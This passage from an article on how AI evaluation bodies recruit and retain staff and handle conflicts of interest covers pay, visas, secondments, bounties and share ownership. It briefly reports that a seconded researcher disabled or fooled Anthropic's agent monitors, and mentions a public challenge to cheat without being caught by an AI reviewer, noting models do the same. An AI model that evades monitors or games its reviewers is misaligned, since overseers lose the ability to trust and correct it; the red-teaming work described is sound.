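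Demand for people with these skills is growing as more countries set up their own evaluation bodies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Australia had opened an AI security centre, a year after a representative of UK AISI visited the country's leaders. One organiser of the visit said governments were "losing pace every day". UK AISI has tried to make newcomers' work easier by publishing its testing software, and in June 2026 it released more of the research tools behind its evaluations. Shared software saves a new institute months of engineering, but the institute still needs skilled staff to work out why a new model keeps stopping halfway through a task.

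### How evaluators could get more people

Higher salaries alone are unlikely to solve the problem. According to its careers page, METR already offers base salaries competitive with top AI labs, but as a nonprofit it can't match the shares that companies offer. Company employees may expect their shares to become worth far more than their salaries, especially before a stock-market listing. Evaluators that outbid one another would also mostly be moving the same people around. METR's president, Chris Painter, thinks clear regulation might persuade more company employees to accept the lower total pay, and that the field could then grow very quickly. This is plausible, since legal authority would make evaluators' jobs more secure and probably more influential.

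METR has one advantage over companies in hiring from abroad. The H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, has an annual cap, but some nonprofit research organisations are exempt from it. METR tells applicants that it can probably sponsor a cap-exempt H-1B.

Unlike poaching, training new people increases the total number of people with frontier skills. METR reported in June 2026 that it had hired researchers from top PhD programmes and given permanent jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors. It has also looked for talent through a popular mathematics channel. 3Blue1Brown's *METR* invites viewers to speed up a piece of code for graphics chips, or to try to get a high score by cheating without being caught by an AI reviewer. People who are good at the second task could be very useful to an evaluator testing models that do the same. But newcomers don't know how companies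 train their latest models, so training them works best if the evaluator can also place them where they will learn this.

Secondments could give evaluators recent knowledge of how AI companies work. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for misbehaviour, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. In October METR described a similar three-week project at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood. Both projects found new weaknesses, so a capable outsider doesn't need years in a company to be useful there. Companies could also lend staff to evaluators. Someone on loan from Google would bring very recent knowledge but would soon return to Google, so they should help with methods and not judge Google's models.

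Evaluators could share specialists whom none of them needs all year, such as virologists or people who write software exploits. If five evaluators each need an exploit writer for ten weeks a year, one full-time person could in principle serve them all. But companies often release models close together, so several evaluators would want that person in the same two weeks. Each developer would also have to trust its secrets to someone who works on competitors' models.

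Paying outsiders is cheaper but takes more staff time than it seems to. When METR offered bounties for new test tasks in December 2023, Barnes promised to answer submissions within 48 hours, and told one contributor struggling with the setup that METR probably didn't have time to help. Bounties might work better for elicitation. An evaluator could publish its score for a released model and pay anyone whose harness substantially raises that score on tasks they haven't seen. If many skilled people tried and nobody succeeded, that would be decent evidence that the original test was thorough. This method would not work for unreleased models, and no evaluator should pay strangers to build better tools for cyberattacks.

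### Conflicts of interest

The people who know most about a company often have friends, shares or a possible future job there. Evaluators have adopted different rules to deal with this. METR accepts no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price for its work, refuses any payment that depends on the results, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates.

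Fees let an evaluator grow with demand, but they also give it a reason to keep its customers happy. In January 2026 Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits but also has a stated public purpose. Such a company can issue shares, which might help it compete for staff. Employees who held shares would gain financially if AI companies bought more evaluations.

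Shares in AI companies are the easiest conflict to remove, because the owner can sell them. Barnes sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a real or apparent conflict with METR's work. She would have done so earlier, but could sell only at certain times, and OpenAI did not let her give them away. In 2021 she had made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI shares she held. Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in evaluating it. The rule is sound, but in a small team it may exclude the only person who recently worked at that company. Selling the shares is better for the evaluator, if the company allows it.

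Friendships are harder to deal with, and Gyges has criticised METR for its staff's social ties to the companies. Barring everyone with friends at Anthropic from assessing it would probably exclude many of the most qualified people. Evaluators can also be biased in the other direction. Benton joined METR believing that humanity may not survive the transition to AI systems smarter than people, and someone with that view could be too quick to accept worrying evidence. METR's record is fairly reassuring here, because its best-known results include both rapid growth in AI capabilities and the experiment in which AI made experienced developers slower.

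Future jobs may be the most neglected problem. An evaluator who hopes to work for Anthropic next year has a reason to evaluate it leniently now, and none of Apollo's published rules deals with this. A long ban on joining a company would remove the temptation but make recruitment even harder, since some people accept an evaluator's lower total pay partly because they can return to AI companies later. A modest rule would require staff to stop evaluating a company as soon as they discuss a job with it, and to wait about six months before working for any company whose rivals' secrets they have seen. By then, much of what they knew about the rivals' models would be out of date.
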